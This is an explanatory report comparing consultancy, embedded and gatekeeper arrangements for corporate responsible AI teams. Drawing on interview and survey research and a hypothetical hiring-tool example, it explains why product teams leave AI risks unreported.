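# Consultancy, Embedded and Gatekeeper Models for Responsible AI Teams

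## What are internal responsible AI teams, and how have they been studied?

A responsible AI team is a group of employees whose job is to find and reduce the harm their own company's AI may do. Companies also call this work AI ethics, AI safety, or trust and safety. The team leaves building products to product teams, which are made up of engineers, designers and managers whose bosses judge them on a product's success.

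Under this division of labor, the people who know most about a product also have the most to gain from launching it. They will tell colleagues about some of its dangers but not about those they missed, thought minor or withheld. These are unreported risks, and whether anyone catches them depends partly on where the company has put its responsible AI staff. There are three main arrangements. Under the consultancy model, the responsible AI team advises when a product team asks or agrees, and the product team decides what to do with the advice. Under the embedded model, responsible AI staff work inside a product group and usually report to its managers. Under the gatekeeper model, a product cannot launch until reviewers outside the product team have approved it.

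### What the team does, and when

According to Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, responsible AI teams usually measure the harms of AI products, advise colleagues on how to reduce them, maintain the software tools for doing so, audit systems internally, and red team products, which means attacking them on purpose to see how they fail. Much of their remaining work involves dealing with other people. *Too Big a Word*, an essay from the research institute Data & Society, describes staff who move between the legal department and the product teams, sit on review boards, and answer to the public and to fellow employees for what the company builds. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, describe a woman at a business-software company who on a given day might speak at a conference, run a closed workshop for people in the same job, write an academic paper or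 check one of her employer's products. Part of her work was to turn the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out problematic customers.

Responsible AI staff spend a surprising amount of time finding out what product teams are planning. Where no rule requires product teams to share their plans, the staff rely on personal contacts to learn about them.

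A product starts as an idea that somebody writes up. A product manager, who sets a product team's priorities, schedule and use of resources, finds the engineers and the money. The team gathers data, trains or buys a model, builds the rest of the product around it, tests the product against its targets and launches it. The team keeps changing the product for as long as people use it. Many companies also require a release review before launch, which may or may not have the power to block it. Objections take more work to address as development goes on. In the first week, a product team can act on "don't use AI for this feature" with almost no extra work. Once the model exists, the same objection may mean gathering new data, training again and missing a deadline. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) heard in interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* that product teams often call in responsible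 AI staff this late, when a trained model is waiting to launch.

### Three models and one hiring tool

The models differ in who starts contact, what the responsible AI staff can see, who decides, and whom the staff report to. The table describes each model in its pure form.

| | Consultancy | Embedded | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the contact? | The product team asks, or accepts an offer of help | Nobody has to; the staff already attend the meetings | The launch rules oblige the product team to submit |
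| What can the staff see? | What the product team shows them | The group's daily work, including plans, data and early test results | The submission, and whatever else the reviewers can demand |
| Who decides? | The product team | The product group's managers | The reviewers, unless a senior executive overrules them |
| Whom do the staff report to? | A manager outside the product group | Usually the product group's managers | A manager outside the product group |

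In a hypothetical case, a software company is building a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for recruiters. The model learned from ten years of hiring decisions, and it marks down anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. This disadvantages parents returning to work, most of whom are women, and people who have been ill. A data scientist on the product team has noticed the pattern in a chart. Because the model's overall accuracy is good, she thinks the flaw is minor and tells nobody.

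Suppose the company uses the consultancy model. Six weeks before launch, the product manager asks the responsible AI team to check whether the tool ranks women lower than men. The team gets a sample of rankings, finds a gap and proposes changes. It also has to talk to the lawyers, because the obvious fix, adding points for women, may be illegal. Data & Society describes this as a common conflict between data science and discrimination law. The product manager then picks the changes that fit the schedule. Nobody has asked about career breaks, though a good adviser might trace the gender gap to them if given the underlying applications and enough time. If the product manager hadn't contacted the team, it might not have learned of the tool until the company announced it.

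If the hiring group had its own responsible AI engineer, she would see the chart on the day the data scientist posted it and could ask about it without being invited. She would probably also understand better than someone outside the group why the model behaves this way. But she would take the matter to the head of hiring products, who controls the launch date and writes her performance review, and who might tell her that it can wait for version two.

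With a gatekeeper, the product manager must file a description of the tool, its data and its test results with reviewers elsewhere in the company. If the reviewers learn of the career-break penalty, they can hold the launch until it is removed. The product manager's only recourse is escalation, which means asking a more senior person or body to decide. But the reviewers may not learn of the penalty, because they work from documents that the product team wrote, and the team probably won't mention career breaks if the form doesn't ask about them.

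In theory, the models differ in how much the staff know and how much they can enforce. A company that moves its staff to gain knowledge may lose some power to enforce, and the reverse may also happen.

Companies seldom seem to fit a single column of the table. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from an association of privacy professionals (the IAPP) and a governance-software company (Credo AI), draws on a 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and finds "no clear best practice" for organizing this work. Some companies had a stand-alone team, others put the work inside a compliance or ethics department, and it was common to split it among privacy, legal, security and risk staff. The arrangement can also change from project to project. One scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that product groups had brought the team in at different stages, with different levels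 of access and very different resources. A company may well keep a central team that advises on request, lend people to its riskiest product groups, and put only certain launches through a binding review. It may also require every product to go through a release review whose findings nobody has to follow, which amounts to a consultancy that product groups must consult. For such companies, it makes more sense to ask which model applied to a particular product at a particular stage than to label the whole firm.

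### How the role arose

These jobs are recent. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of the research, starts its search in 2018 because most technology companies began to engage actively with the subject that year. The industry had just been through a series of scandals, and Metcalf and colleagues list the data firm Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum, racial bias in facial recognition, and tools for the battlefield and for immigration enforcement. Journalists, scholars and some of the companies' own employees pressed for a response, and companies responded partly by hiring.

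Metcalf and colleagues call the people in these new posts "ethics owners". In corporate speech, owning something means being responsible for it across many parts of a company without doing all the work oneself. The researchers interviewed 17 people. Fifteen had some such responsibility in their jobs, and the other two were outspoken employees without supervisory duties. All worked, or had worked, at companies with more than 1,000 staff and a sizeable presence in California. The researchers also drew on their own fieldwork at industry meetings.

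Much of what they found concerns where ethics work should sit within a company. Interviewees found it easier to say where it should not sit than where it should, because legal, policy, research, content moderation and product design all had a partial claim to it. Reporting lines were often unsettled too. An ethics owner might report to an inward-facing executive, such as the chief technical officer, or to a more outward-facing one, such as the chief executive or the head lawyer. In practice, the role tended to fill whatever gap the existing departments had left.

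Metcalf and colleagues also describe three beliefs that shaped what ethics owners could do: that people in the industry are the best judges of its problems, that social problems have technical fixes, and that the market rewards the best solutions. The first belief bears most directly on unreported risks, because companies relied on engineers to judge whether a harm was technically realistic, which left the engineers free to dismiss it. The market also limited ethics owners. A senior research leader explained that any ethics process had to add value for its users, because otherwise "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to." This fits the consultancy model well and suggests that some early teams advised on request less by design than because they had been given no other power.

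*Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020), a follow-up report by two of the same researchers, uses interviews and observation to describe the tensions in the job. One was that the companies' usual metrics often could not capture what ethics owners achieved. Another was that ethics owners had information about users but not about everyone else a product affects. In the hiring example, the user is the recruiter. An applicant who never gets a call is not a customer, so they don't file support tickets or appear in satisfaction scores.

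The role has since become more formal. Deng and colleagues report that early studies mostly describe individual advocates improvising, while studies from 2023 onward describe dedicated posts, written procedures, mandatory checklists and oversight committees. In one study they review, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and the practitioners saw a general shift toward taking AI ethics seriously.

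### Decoupling

Adding posts and committees does not necessarily reduce the number of harmful products. Organizational sociologists use "decoupling" to mean a gap between an organization's stated policy and its practice, or between its practice and the results. As Ali and colleagues describe it, organizations under outside pressure adopt formal structures to look legitimate, while daily work continues much as before. They give the example of a school principal who announces a new teaching policy but is not usually in the classroom to see what the teachers do.

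The two gaps are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. If the software company requires a fairness test before every launch and the hiring group skips it, there is a gap between policy and practice. The gap is between practice and results if the group runs the test every time but files the result and ships the same rankings. Ali and colleagues adopt the view of organizational theorists Bromley and Powell that this second gap is more common where outcomes are hard to measure and where insiders champion an outside cause. Both conditions hold for AI ethics.

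Decoupling can happen in good faith, when a sincere team follows a careful procedure and still lets harm through. Data & Society give the example of a social media company that rigorously reviews its moderation decisions in the name of transparency, but applies them unevenly and without regard to context. Critics often accuse the industry of ethics washing, meaning a show of concern for the sake of reputation, and some of that surely happens. But Ali and colleagues reject the simplest version of this charge, because the staff they interviewed did get products changed, though inconsistently and through personal persuasion.

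An organization chart is therefore weak evidence of which of the three models a company follows, because it records policy rather than practice. A company may describe its release review as a gate even though every product team knows that no product has ever failed it, and a team with only advisory powers may stop launches because a vice president listens to its head. Ahlawat and colleagues built this distinction into their study by asking separately whether responsible AI staff managed to make their practices routine and whether those practices then changed any product. Outsiders can find out about routines fairly easily, but to learn whether a product changed, and whether it would have changed anyway, they have to reconstruct a decision that the company has usually kept private.

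### What the evidence consists of

Researchers have learned most of what they know about these teams by asking people. Deng and colleagues collected 161 peer-reviewed studies of responsible AI work in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The number of papers per year rose from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them questions as they go, and only two ran controlled experiments.

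The most consistent finding in this literature is that companies give responsible AI work low priority. More than 120 of the 161 papers report it, from the earliest to the most recent. These amount to far fewer than 120 independent measurements, because the profession is small and the same few large employers probably appear under pseudonyms in many of the papers. People in almost any support function would also tell an interviewer that they need more staff. The finding is believable mainly because the interviewees give specific details. They describe evaluations squeezed into the product team's remaining days, managers who assigned engineers to model development instead of responsible AI work, and leaders who pushed back when the work threatened to delay a launch.

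Interviews are good for gathering this kind of detail. If people at several companies describe a product manager who agreed with every recommendation and then ran out of time, that is decent evidence that risks can get lost this way, and a company can use it to decide where to look. Employees can also describe in interviews how objecting has hurt them, which would not appear in a log of decisions.

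Interviews cannot show what share of unreported risks each structure catches. If a structure catches *c* of these risks in a year and misses *m*, its catch rate is *c*/(*c* + *m*). Staff can roughly remember *c*, but they know only about the misses that came to light later, through a complaint, a news story or an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gatekeeper caught 40 unreported risks and missed 160, while an advisory team caught 10 and missed 10. The gatekeeper's catch rate would be 20% and the advisory team's 50%, but an interviewer who visited both would hear four times as many success stories from the gatekeeper.

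Outsiders have trouble even with *c*. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely speak of the products they chose not to launch, so a responsible AI team's best work may leave no public trace. Companies also don't choose their structures at random. A firm may install a binding review just after a scandal, so binding reviews will appear in the data alongside many known harms that they didn't cause.

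### Who talks, and what they may say

Confidentiality also limits the evidence. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, and four of the 25 who agreed would not let the researchers record them. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results, because employees with the worst stories may have signed the strictest agreements, but people who left a company in anger may be the most willing to talk.

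The way these studies recruited participants also biases their samples. Both Ali and colleagues and Ahlawat and colleagues found some of their interviewees by asking participants to suggest others, which is a sensible way into a small field but tends to stay within one circle of acquaintances. *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023) used a recruitment agency and reached 23 people at ten organizations, but it looked for practitioners who already thought about responsible AI in their daily work, and all but one had a US employer. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2020) selected interviewees partly on whether their work had a direct impact on products, so teams without that impact were unlikely to appear. The people responsible AI teams work with are studied even less, although unreported risks begin on the product side. Deng and colleagues note that researchers have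 concentrated on machine-learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and user researchers, and call for more work on product managers, lawyers and executives.

The anonymity that makes people willing to talk also removes information needed to compare team structures. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed people from eight companies but did not show who worked at which, to reduce the chance that a reader could identify anyone. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a more recent interview study, blurs employers, job titles, technologies and locations for the same reason. This is ethically right, but it means that a reader often cannot tell how a company that missed a risk was structured, and so cannot pool the stories from many papers to see whether one model does better.

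Some of the researchers work for the companies in question. About a fifth of the 161 papers have contributors from industry. The Ali study has four authors, one of whom was at Google, and the Deng review has nine, five of whom are at Microsoft Research. All nine had also published studies of the kind under review. Industry researchers know the work from the inside and can often get access that outsiders cannot, but they also have an employer to consider when they choose a question or word a conclusion. None of this shows that a company altered a finding, but results that academic and industry authors reach separately deserve somewhat more weight.

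The evidence is also Western, and largely American. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of papers with US participants (130 of 161 in one passage, about 38% in another), but only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Location matters to how this work is organized. One of the reviewed studies, published by Sloane and colleagues in 2022, found that Germany's tradition of worker councils had helped to establish ethics frameworks there. Most of the papers also deal with systems that predict or classify rather than with generative AI. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI, and they name developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places that researchers still need to study.

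### Has anyone compared the models by results?

No study appears to have compared consultancy, embedded and gatekeeper arrangements by the harms they prevent. Deng and colleagues report none in their review, and none has turned up outside it. Experiments in this field tend to address narrower questions. *AI LEGO* (2025), for example, randomly assigned 18 practitioners to six teams to study how engineers, product managers and designers work together early in a design. The participants were strangers with no launch date and no shared boss, so the experiment lacked the pressures on which the three models differ.

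Research on related questions has the same gap. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which analyzes 1,123 publicly known AI incidents, notes that earlier research lacks quantitative evidence on whether internal monitoring is associated with better compliance. Monitoring is easier to measure than a team's position. Opinions on how to position teams are easier to find than evidence. The panelists in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* favor centralized or cross-functional teams because, they argue, somebody has to be in charge of strategy and expertise. This is a reasonable argument about coordination, but it doesn't establish whether a central team hears about more risks than an embedded one.

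The closest thing to outcome data comes from EY, a consultancy that sells advice on responsible AI. In its survey of 975 senior executives, reported in *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, companies that had defined responsible AI principles had experienced 30% fewer AI risks than companies that had not. Those with oversight committees and real-time monitoring also did better. These are correlations, and well-run companies may have both more committees and fewer accidents. An oversight committee could also belong to any of the three models. A bigger problem is that the survey counts the risks executives know about, so a company that looks harder could appear to have more of them. When EY asked the same executives to match five AI risks to the right controls, 12% got all five right.

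## Why do product teams leave risks unreported?

In the hiring example, a data scientist saw that the model penalized career breaks but told nobody because she thought the flaw was minor. She could also have stayed silent because she had never charted career breaks and didn't know about the penalty, or because she understood what it would do to applicants but feared her manager's reaction. People outside the product team can't tell these cases apart, because in each one they receive a form that doesn't mention career breaks.

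Product teams may leave a risk unreported because they haven't recognized it, think it is minor, or are afraid to mention it, and these causes need different remedies. A colleague who asks a data scientist about odd patterns will probably hear about a flaw she thinks is minor, but not about one she hasn't noticed, and perhaps not about one she is afraid to mention. Training may teach her what to look for without making it safer to speak up. No study appears to have measured what share of unreported risks each cause accounts for, but researchers have learned a fair amount about how each arises.

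### Risks that nobody recognizes

Interviews are a poor way to study unrecognized risks, because people can't describe what they didn't notice. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore watched people work for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, a study of responsible AI (RAI). Most earlier research had dealt with champions, the employees who push for responsible AI work from conviction or because they were assigned to. This study focused on non-champions, who don't push for it and make up most of the workforce.

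They studied one technology organization that was trying to introduce responsible AI practices across all its work. Between April and November 2023, they observed about 22 hours of meetings: three governance team meetings, eight project meetings, and four sessions in which a governance team member worked one-on-one with a data scientist. They also interviewed two governance champions and three data scientists, and talked informally with two developers.

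The governance team had written templates with step-by-step instructions, offered training based on academic and industry practice, coached people and followed up on their progress, but little of this reached the projects. One data scientist filling in a system design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part about tracing data sources, which she needed for her own task. In the project meetings that governance staff attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organization made her. Another team completed them only afterward, to show clients that it had complied. A reviewer would have seen a full set of answers in that team's templates and could not have told that the team had never used the questions to look for risks.

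After several project meetings, the researchers also asked one data scientist what responsible AI concerns the project might raise. The data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project." Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. People who have read many stories about race and gender bias may think responsible AI covers nothing else, so a data scientist whose model doesn't involve race or gender may not consider privacy, safety or bias against other groups.

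That explanation is a conjecture, but it fits what Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, heard from 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Nearly half of them brought up privacy laws or similar rules, and they had learned to think about bias from well-known scandals. These rules and scandals helped them see some harms but not others. One participant, who did AI research for the military, worried more about measurable bias inside a weapon than about bias in his customers' choice of whom to target.

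The field study was limited to one organization, and the researchers saw meetings but not ordinary desk work. They relied on notes because they could not record. They also did not examine the models for harm, so the data scientist who saw no concerns may have been right about that project. But the data scientist answered without stopping to think, and there was probably more to find, since practitioners in a later experiment by the same researchers named far more kinds of harm after reading vivid stories about their own systems.

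Sometimes a product team is not in a position to see a risk. A student building software to detect cancer told Widder and Nafus that he didn't know how the X-ray images were made or even what the machine looked like, so he could not judge the limits of his data. Companies that build on other companies' models have a similar difficulty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three reasons why the final user of such a system may not know its risks: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realize that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact. Risks of this last kind could go unreported even if every supplier reported honestly on its own component.

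### Risks that seem minor, or somebody else's

Employees often notice a problem but decide that it doesn't deserve anyone's time. Outsiders rarely hear teams discuss such problems, so for *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) recruited 16 people in four existing teams, three from two large companies and one from an activist group. Each team spent an hour and a half on a card game that pairs a technology with an awkward circumstance, such as autonomous food delivery with a blind customer, and players discussed what could go wrong. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually about how the game compared with discussions at work.

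The corporate players described constant pressure to keep concerns small and practical. One recalled that some engineers at her company dismissed objections by saying, "that's an edge case, that's never going to happen." An edge case is a situation outside a product's normal use. Engineers have to ignore some edge cases to finish a product, and they may be right that a failure is rare. But a failure that is rare in testing can still harm many people. If it affects one in ten thousand users and the product has fifty million, it will affect five thousand people.

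Players also spoke of "scope", meaning the issues their team could expect to act on. Concerns about the climate impact of large language models fell outside it, as did most harms without a technical fix. The companies' own tools reinforced this. One participant said the internal questionnaires covered topics like the use of protected demographic data more than a platform's wider effects on society. This suggests that checklists in general can discourage reporting, because employees may assume that anything left off the list is too minor to raise.

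Other people think a risk is serious but not theirs to deal with. Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that engineers can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity saves a great deal of effort, but it also encourages engineers to see responsibility as divided in the same way. One of their interviewees had built a machine translation demo from existing components. He knew that translations could be biased, but he did not take full responsibility for the framework because others had written it. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and the client who deployed the service to be accountable for it. He seemed to regard this as a description of how the work was divided, and Widder and Nafus did not think he was making excuses. A machine-learning engineer quoted in *No One to Blame* (2026) similarly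 said, "I am just using someone else's component."

The same thing can happen inside one company. In *The social dynamics of ethical decision-making in a corporate entity*, Baljević, Prior and Dovey followed the development of a data product for 18 months at a construction and property company with about 11,000 employees. The company had added a check on the ethical use of data that products had to pass before going live with a customer. Most interviewees did not know the check existed. Asked who was responsible for it, they named nine different types of role, and the people in those roles seemed unaware that they were responsible. One interviewee said the ethical use of data was "not seen as a risk." Baljević worked at the company and her job included introducing the responsible use of data, so she was partly studying how colleagues had received her own efforts. That may have biased her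 judgment of the managers, but it is unlikely to explain why interviewees named so many different roles.

There is good evidence that people dismiss risks in these ways, because they describe doing so in similar words across several studies. It is much less clear whether they were wrong to do so. The researchers did not generally track which dismissed concerns later hurt somebody, and some edge cases are too rare to matter.

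### Product managers as "guardrails"

If engineers leave these judgments to others, product managers seem the obvious people to make them, since they set priorities and control the schedule. Earlier studies, including the interviews by Ali and colleagues, portrayed product managers as the people everyone else had to persuade. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) reports product managers' own views, drawing on interviews with 25 in the United States, most of them at technology companies, and a survey of 303 people in product management and related jobs in several countries. All the participants were using generative AI at work or building it into products.

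The interviewees did not think the decision was theirs. They saw themselves as what the study calls "guardrails", who uphold standards set by senior leaders, and not as "gatekeepers", who decide on ethical questions independently. (A gatekeeper in this sense is a product manager, whereas reviewers under the gatekeeper model sit outside the product team.) Many assumed that another department had already dealt with the matter. An interviewee the study calls Peter described how many teams and how much bureaucracy a product passes through before launch, and said he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." Smith and colleagues point out that if engineers think product managers decide, and product managers think their own bosses decide, it is hard to say who makes the final decision.

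Hiring a responsible AI team may make this worse. Smith and colleagues found that people who believed others were handling the issue mostly worked at larger, more specialized organizations. A player in the card-game study also said that ethics was not his job because "we have people that do that." Nobody has tested whether product teams report fewer risks after a company appoints specialists, but this is plausible. The effect would be worst where the specialists hear only about projects that product teams bring to them.

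Uncertainty also kept product managers from acting. In the survey, 77% said they or their team struggled because it was unclear what responsibility looked like, far more than cited a lack of resources (46%), training (39%) or incentives (37%). Jae, an interviewee, said many people did not know what to test or how to think about risk. Jae added that someone who did know might still hesitate, because promotions depended on shipping products.

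About four in five respondents had nevertheless adopted at least one responsible AI practice. The most common was protecting data privacy, at 47%. Only 25% had audited a generative AI tool, and 14% had red teamed one. Most product managers already know about privacy risks and can often take precautions alone. Audits and red teaming can find risks that nobody had recognized, but they require money, specialists and a manager's approval.

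Smith and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of adopting each practice varied with conditions at work, after adjusting for company size and industry. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Depending on the practice, the odds of adoption were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high with leadership commitment, 1.83 to 7.06 times as high with responsible AI principles, and 2.20 to 14.44 times as high with a policy on generative AI. The 14.44 figure was for red teaming and similar tests.

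The study describes some practices as up to fourteen times more likely under the right conditions. This overstates the result, because odds are not the same as likelihood. Suppose that 25% of product managers would carry out a practice without leadership commitment. Multiplying their odds by 1.94 raises that to 39%, and multiplying by 4.42 raises it to 60%. The practice would be at most 2.4 times as likely, which is still a large difference.

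Leadership may not be the cause, though. The same people reported both the conditions and the practices, and an employee who cares about responsible AI may be more likely both to notice what executives say about it and to run tests. Only about half of the survey respondents described themselves as product managers; many of the rest worked in product marketing or design. Google funded the research, and a large California technology company helped recruit the interviewees. Most importantly for unreported risks, the survey counted practices, not the problems they uncovered. The interviews do suggest one way leaders could affect reporting directly. A product manager called Arjun said that clear expectations from leaders free other employees to "say the thing they're worried about."

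### Risks that people know about and keep back

Employees have many reasons not to report risks. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them, asking whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were told to work on. The engineers decided for themselves what counted as an ethical concern, and their answers ranged from bugs to the purpose of whole industries. Many of the systems did not involve AI, but anyone in a product team would recognize the obstacles the engineers met.

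Money was the most obvious reason. Engineers with families, debts or medical conditions said they had less freedom to object, while others could speak up because they had savings or parents who would take them in. Immigrants on work visas had more to lose, because losing their job could mean having to find another quickly or leave the country. Some participants feared bad references. One, who worked on aid projects, said a director had responded to his concern by telling him that his career in that small sector was more or less over. Hostile managers discouraged people from speaking up, but so did likable ones. One engineer found it easier to press his concern after he started working remotely, because he cared less about his manager's opinion of him.

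Employees also adjust what they say depending on who is listening. Players in the card-game study said they could talk freely because no boss was present, and one noted that nothing he said would affect his next month's paycheck. Another had heard that she was "too negative at work" and had begun to save her disagreements for the things she felt most strongly about. A woman without an engineering background said she doubted herself when a man with 20 years at the company said something she thought was wrong. On one team that played with its manager, however, her subordinates said they did not censor themselves, though they had all worked on ethics professionally and considered one another peers. These observations come from 16 people, and the researchers warn against generalizing from them.

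Often an engineer does raise a concern, but a manager doesn't pass it on. One engineer in *It's about power* was asked to round down the coordinates of properties in a system that decided who could get insurance. He realized that the rounding would wrongly deny some people flood coverage and suggested that the system mark borderline cases for a further check. The client said she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he did not do the work, and he eventually quit. From his point of view, he had reported the risk. But if the company had a responsible AI team, that team would not have known about it, because the people who could have passed the concern on had decided not to.

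By contrast, when the same engineer found a bug in software that simulated construction cranes, his colleagues investigated and traced it to a data entry error. Several well-publicized crane accidents had recently made everybody nervous, and nobody's business plan depended on the bug. Widder and colleagues found that concerns were generally harder to resolve the more they called an organization's goals into question. If this holds elsewhere, product teams will tend to keep back the risks whose fixes would most threaten the organization's goals.

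Some people act on a concern without reporting it. Widder and Nafus interviewed an engineer whose team had been offered a contract to track the movements of garment workers. In the client's videos, she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized that the system would count their breaks as doing nothing. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who had looked at the footage. The team quietly gave the project low priority until the client went away. This probably spared the workers some harm, but her employer had no record of the reason and could have accepted a similar contract the next month.

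It is hard to say how common this is. Widder, Zhen and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their results can't show what share of engineers have them. Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024 for *A New Digital Divide?* (2025). Of these developers, 78% thought technology products could unintentionally undermine democratic ideals, and about half of that group saw unintended negative effects in their own company's products. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports, from the same survey, that more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and that most said they would turn a blind eye if their job put them in a compromising position. These figures are only a rough indication that product teams know more than they report, because developers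 can regret a project without having hidden a risk.

A lack of complaints can also be misleading. In the survey, 38% of developers at small start-ups thought their product was doing society more harm than good, compared with 11% at large firms. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that start-ups may build riskier products or have less oversight, but also that employees of large firms may be more careful about admitting harm.

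Researchers disagree about whether product teams mainly fail to recognize risks or lack the power to address them. Widder, Zhen and colleagues argue that tools and courses focus too much on helping engineers spot issues and too little on helping them get issues resolved. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) supports this view. It summarizes Alessia Vlasceanu's interviews with engineers in technology, finance and other fields, who could readily name risks but lacked the authority to act. They also said that raising concerns hurt them professionally. Nahar and colleagues, however, observed data scientists who showed no interest even though they had a supportive governance team available.

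The studies probably disagree in large part because they looked at different people. People who agree to an interview about ethics are likely to have thought about ethics already, and the interviewer's questions will remind them of more concerns. Nahar and colleagues mostly observed people who had come to a meeting about something else. The findings may still be compatible, because the engineers Widder and Nafus studied could see harms once they stepped outside their role as developers, for example when friends asked what they did for a living. The same person may therefore miss a risk while completing a template but later describe it fluently to a researcher. If so, a responsible AI team would learn more from a conversation than from a form, as long as the person it talks to feels safe.

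### Three steps to catching an unreported risk

Catching a risk without the product team's help takes three steps. The responsible AI team has to know that the project exists and see at least some of the work, it has to recognize the risk in what it sees, and then somebody has to change, delay or cancel the product. The property company's check failed at the first step because hardly anyone knew about it. Templates that a team fills in afterward may get reviewers past the first step but make them unlikely to recognize the risk. In the insurance case, an engineer recognized the risk and even proposed a remedy, but the people with the power to act refused.

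The expected number of catches is the number of projects with an unreported risk, multiplied by the chance of success at each step. Suppose a company has twelve such projects, with one unreported risk in each. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Model | Contact | Recognition | Action | Risks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 12 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.7 |
| Embedded | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4 |
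| Gatekeeper | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 12 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 3.1 |
| Gatekeeper with weaker recognition | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 12 × 0.95 × 0.15 × 0.9 = 1.5 |

Here the advisers are good at spotting risks but see only a fifth of the projects, and product teams follow their advice less than half the time. Embedded staff work in half of the product groups and know the projects well, but their managers overrule them half the time. The gatekeeper reviews nearly every project and can almost always enforce its decisions, but it relies on documents from people who may have missed a risk, thought it minor or preferred not to mention it.

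With these numbers the gatekeeper catches the most risks, although it still misses about nine of the twelve. If its chance of recognizing a risk falls from 0.3 to 0.15, it catches half as many, which is fewer than the embedded staff catch. The two catch the same number when the gatekeeper recognizes about 23% of the risks in the projects it reviews. A company choosing between them would therefore need to know how much its reviewers can learn from a submission. Giving the reviewers more power would hardly help, since a gatekeeper with the 0.15 chance would catch only 1.7 risks even if it could enforce every decision. The consultancy misses risks mainly because its advisers see too few projects. If they saw all twelve and nothing else changed, they would catch 3.4 risks, more than the gatekeeper does.

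The ranking depends entirely on the invented numbers, and no study supplies real ones. The example also treats all twelve risks as equally serious, but a company might reasonably prefer to catch one lethal flaw over three minor ones. It ignores cost, although embedding someone in half of the product groups may take many more people than running a review. It also assumes that the projects a responsible AI team has contact with are typical of the rest. That is doubtful for the consultancy, because product teams that ask for advice are probably more open about their problems, so the unreported risks may be concentrated in projects the advisers never see. Embedded staff could do better than the example suggests if the company puts them in its riskiest groups.

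The least realistic assumption may be that the number of unreported risks stays at twelve whichever model the company picks. A data scientist might mention a worrying chart to an adviser who can only make suggestions, but leave it out of a document that could stop her team's launch. The gatekeeper would then start with more unreported risks than the consultancy. It could also start with fewer, if a product team that expects a binding review looks for problems early and fixes them before submitting anything.

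## What does a team that advises on request miss?

In the invented example above, the advisers missed most of the risks because they saw only a fifth of the projects. Interviews with real advisers show how they miss projects, and how a product team can ask for advice and then make little use of it. The fullest account comes from a 2022 study by Ali and colleagues. Of their 25 interviewees, 21 worked or had worked on responsible AI and four did other work in machine learning. The interviewees' employers ranged in size from about 6,000 staff to hundreds of thousands. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. These were public events, so the study's evidence about meetings between advisers and product teams comes mainly from the advisers.

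### How a project reaches the team

One adviser told Ahlawat and colleagues that their team had product managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to "go out and find the products to work with." Advisers gave talks on fairness metrics, presented famous failures as case studies and piloted workshops with people they already knew. One adviser who tried to track upcoming launches said product teams sometimes kept the dates secret.

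Many potential clients don't know that the team exists. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies from acquaintances are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the advisers' complaints.

Some people know about the advisers but see no reason to consult them. Ali and colleagues interviewed Siva (a pseudonym), a director at a large technology company, who said, "I haven't had the need to consult the fairness team." He argued that a small team could not keep auditing every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He said he had never noticed a fairness problem shortly before or after a launch, and that such problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticized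 the company, including his part of the business, for racial bias in its algorithms.

The researchers do not say whether Siva ran any of the criticized products, and he was right that a small team can't audit everything. But his case shows how the consultancy model can fail even when no one refuses advice. He believed he had nothing to ask about, and a team that advises only on request has no right to check.

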